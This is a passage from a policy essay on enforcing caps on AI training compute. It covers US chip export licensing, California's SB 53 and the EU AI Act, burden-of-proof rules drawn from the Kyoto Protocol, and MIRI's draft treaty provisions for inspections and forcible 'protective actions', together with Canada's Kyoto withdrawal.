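MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can do in a second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. An H100 has a MacTOPS of 495 with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, and the threshold is 12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 9.5e24 FLOP a year. That would be enough for nine of the largest training runs MIRI's agreement permits, but not quite for one model at the EU's threshold of 1e25.

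The rule works roughly like a capacity cap, except that the government can let a customer exceed the cap. The duty falls on the suppliers and, indirectly, on the data centres, which need American chips, but not on Chinese developers. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the department treats it as a possible violator. The department expects about a hundred more applications a year and will decide each one individually, without published criteria.

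ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but raises several doubts about it. One concerns an exemption for chips that a company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people. DayOne, which operates the two largest data centres for Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Someone would have to check whether that company was using the chips to rank videos or to train a language model.

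Smuggling is another concern. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's chips. The rule also doesn't yet apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

The largest doubt is whether Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, has the political will to do so. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of having stalled a crackdown on diverted chips. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China's access to frontier-scale compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

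Governments could enforce a general cap the same way, by refusing chips to any developer above its allowance. This works as long as developers have no other source of chips. China makes its own, so an American licence can reduce Chinese companies' compute but can't set their total.

### What existing statutes punish

California's SB 53 bars large developers from publishing materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI's final training runs cost in 2024.

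The law could still make a voluntary cap enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so exceeding a cap written into that framework would break the law. Dean and Larsen want compute reports in these frameworks for a similar reason. However, a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers' safety practices. If legislators also required developers to keep a compute log, an auditor who already has access to a company's records could check it too.

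The EU AI Act allows much larger fines, which for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, with 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, 3% is about $390 million, still less than those final runs cost. The European Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market, which would probably hurt more than the fine. But a developer can train a model with ten times the act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP and still comply, as long as it notifies the Commission and meets the safety duties.

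None of these laws caps compute, so a cap would need a new statute. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 seats in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin considers an override unlikely at today's level of concern. He is discussing AI bills in general, and a cap would be among the hardest to pass.

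Congress would also have to choose an enforcer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Amodei would prefer a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Both proposals concern tests before release, but a compute cap needs an enforcer that can act earlier, because a developer would breach it during training.

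### Who has to prove a breach?

If national laws on both sides worked well, the treaty would have little to enforce. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) think the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. In the companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But a government that expects to gain a lasting lead may disagree, and then one side will sooner or later accuse the other of cheating.

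A government that accuses another of breaking a treaty normally has to prove it, and a court can settle the dispute only if both governments accept the court's authority. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued until the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Because the evidence was ambiguous, the United States could either tolerate the suspected violation or end the limit for both sides.

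Kyoto's drafters partly reversed the burden of proof. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions report. If the data were incomplete, the teams could replace them with a cautious estimate that was likely to be too high, which gave the country a reason to produce better data. In 2008 the protocol's enforcement branch found that Greece's system for measuring emissions didn't meet the standard. It suspended Greece from emissions trading until Greece fixed the problem, and it could do so without anyone showing that Greece had emitted too much.

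A compute treaty could adopt this rule by assuming that any chips a country can't account for ran at full speed all year. If 20,000 H100s were unaccounted for, inspectors could add 6.2e26 FLOP to the country's total, instead of the 2.5e26 the chips would have performed at 40% utilisation. A country could then keep its logs secret if it accepted a smaller usable allowance. The rule helps only with chips that inspectors know about.

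### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The annotated draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has the most detailed enforcement procedure of the compute proposals. A country that suspects another of a breach notifies it and the agency. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser isn't satisfied, the agency's Executive Council can vote for an inspection, and the accused country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Each country must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

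If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on data centres. A country may also take protective actions on its own if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, even if the suspect never signed it.

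Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits on training counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to prove that the training run took place, but not what it was for.

*If Anyone Builds It* sets conditions on the use of force. Except in an emergency, countries must try measures such as sanctions first. Force must be proportionate and end when the danger does, and the country using it must publicly explain its action. Other parties promise not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate against it, and the council reviews it afterwards.

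Although the deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish a run at the draft's limit of 1e24 FLOP in about seven hours, long before its government had to acknowledge a complaint. So the procedure could only punish such a run or prevent the next one.

The article on force faces serious legal objections. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run isn't an armed attack. The draft relies on a right to act pre-emptively, which many governments reject. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop a weapon that didn't yet exist, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The parties also can't sign away the rights of a country that stays outside the treaty.

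The practical objections are at least as strong. The country that wants to attack decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council reviews that decision only after the attack. In 2003 the United States was confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and it was wrong. A promise not to retaliate is also unlikely to hold after an actual attack. Neither the United States nor China would lightly bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so the threat would mostly apply to weaker countries.

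The drafters answer that no treaty can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. If governments would attack a superintelligence project anyway, rules about warning, proportionality and an end date may do some good. The argument depends on the belief that the project could kill everyone, so it can't justify force against a country that used 1.1e28 FLOP when the yearly ceiling was 1e28.

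### Kyoto's milder penalty, and Canada's exit

An excess of that size needs a proportionate penalty, like the one in the Kyoto Protocol. Each country received an emissions total for the five years from 2008 to 2012 and could decide which of six gases to cut, and where. For every tonne above the total, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its budget for the next period. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back within the limits and couldn't sell allowances to other countries in the meantime.

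Canada had promised to emit 6% less than in 1990, but by 2009 it was emitting about 17% more. The table sets its 1990 emissions at 100 and shows the result if it had stayed at the 2009 level throughout.

| Canada's account | Units |
|---|---|
| Budget for 2008–2012 (5 × 94) | 470 |
| Emissions (5 × 117) | 585 |
| Excess | 115 |
| Deduction from the next budget (115 × 1.3) | 149.5 |
| What would remain of an equal budget for the next five years | 320.5 |

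The remainder is 64 units a year, so Canada would have had to cut its emissions by 45% or buy many allowances abroad. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the first target would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars and announced that Canada would leave. The protocol required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, just before the period ended, and Canada never had to make up for its excess emissions.

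Canadian law didn't stop the government either. In 2007 the opposition parties passed an act that required the government to plan for meeting the Kyoto target. An environmental group sued when the government produced a plan that openly fell short of the target, but in 2008 a federal court held that judges couldn't enforce the act's duties. Parliament repealed the act in 2012, after the governing party had won a majority.

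The penalty had other problems besides Canada's exit. The deduction came out of a future budget, which the country that had exceeded its budget would first have to accept. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, so they had no budget to deduct from. The protocol also required an amendment to make any penalty legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

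In a compute treaty, the same penalty would be harsher than it looks if software kept becoming more efficient. A country that used 1.2e28 FLOP against a ceiling of 1e28 would lose 2.6e27 the next year, leaving it 7.4e27. If software became three times as efficient in that year, the lost FLOP could have done 3.9 times as much work as the excess did (1.3 × 3). A country that only wanted more compute would be foolish to accept those terms. A country racing to be first might accept them, or might not expect to be in the treaty when the deduction was made.

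Shorter budget periods would make Canada's manoeuvre harder. With yearly ceilings and a year's notice, a country couldn't leave until at least one more budget period had ended. MIRI's rule goes further by requiring a departing country to give up its large chip clusters first, though a country that had decided to break the limits probably wouldn't give them up voluntarily.

The other parties would therefore need something to withhold from a country that leaves. Salib wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into a deal, and the same threat could be used to keep China in it. China could make a similar threat, since American industry depends on its rare earths. Both governments already use such restrictions in other disputes, so the threat would work only if complying with the cap brought some relief from them.
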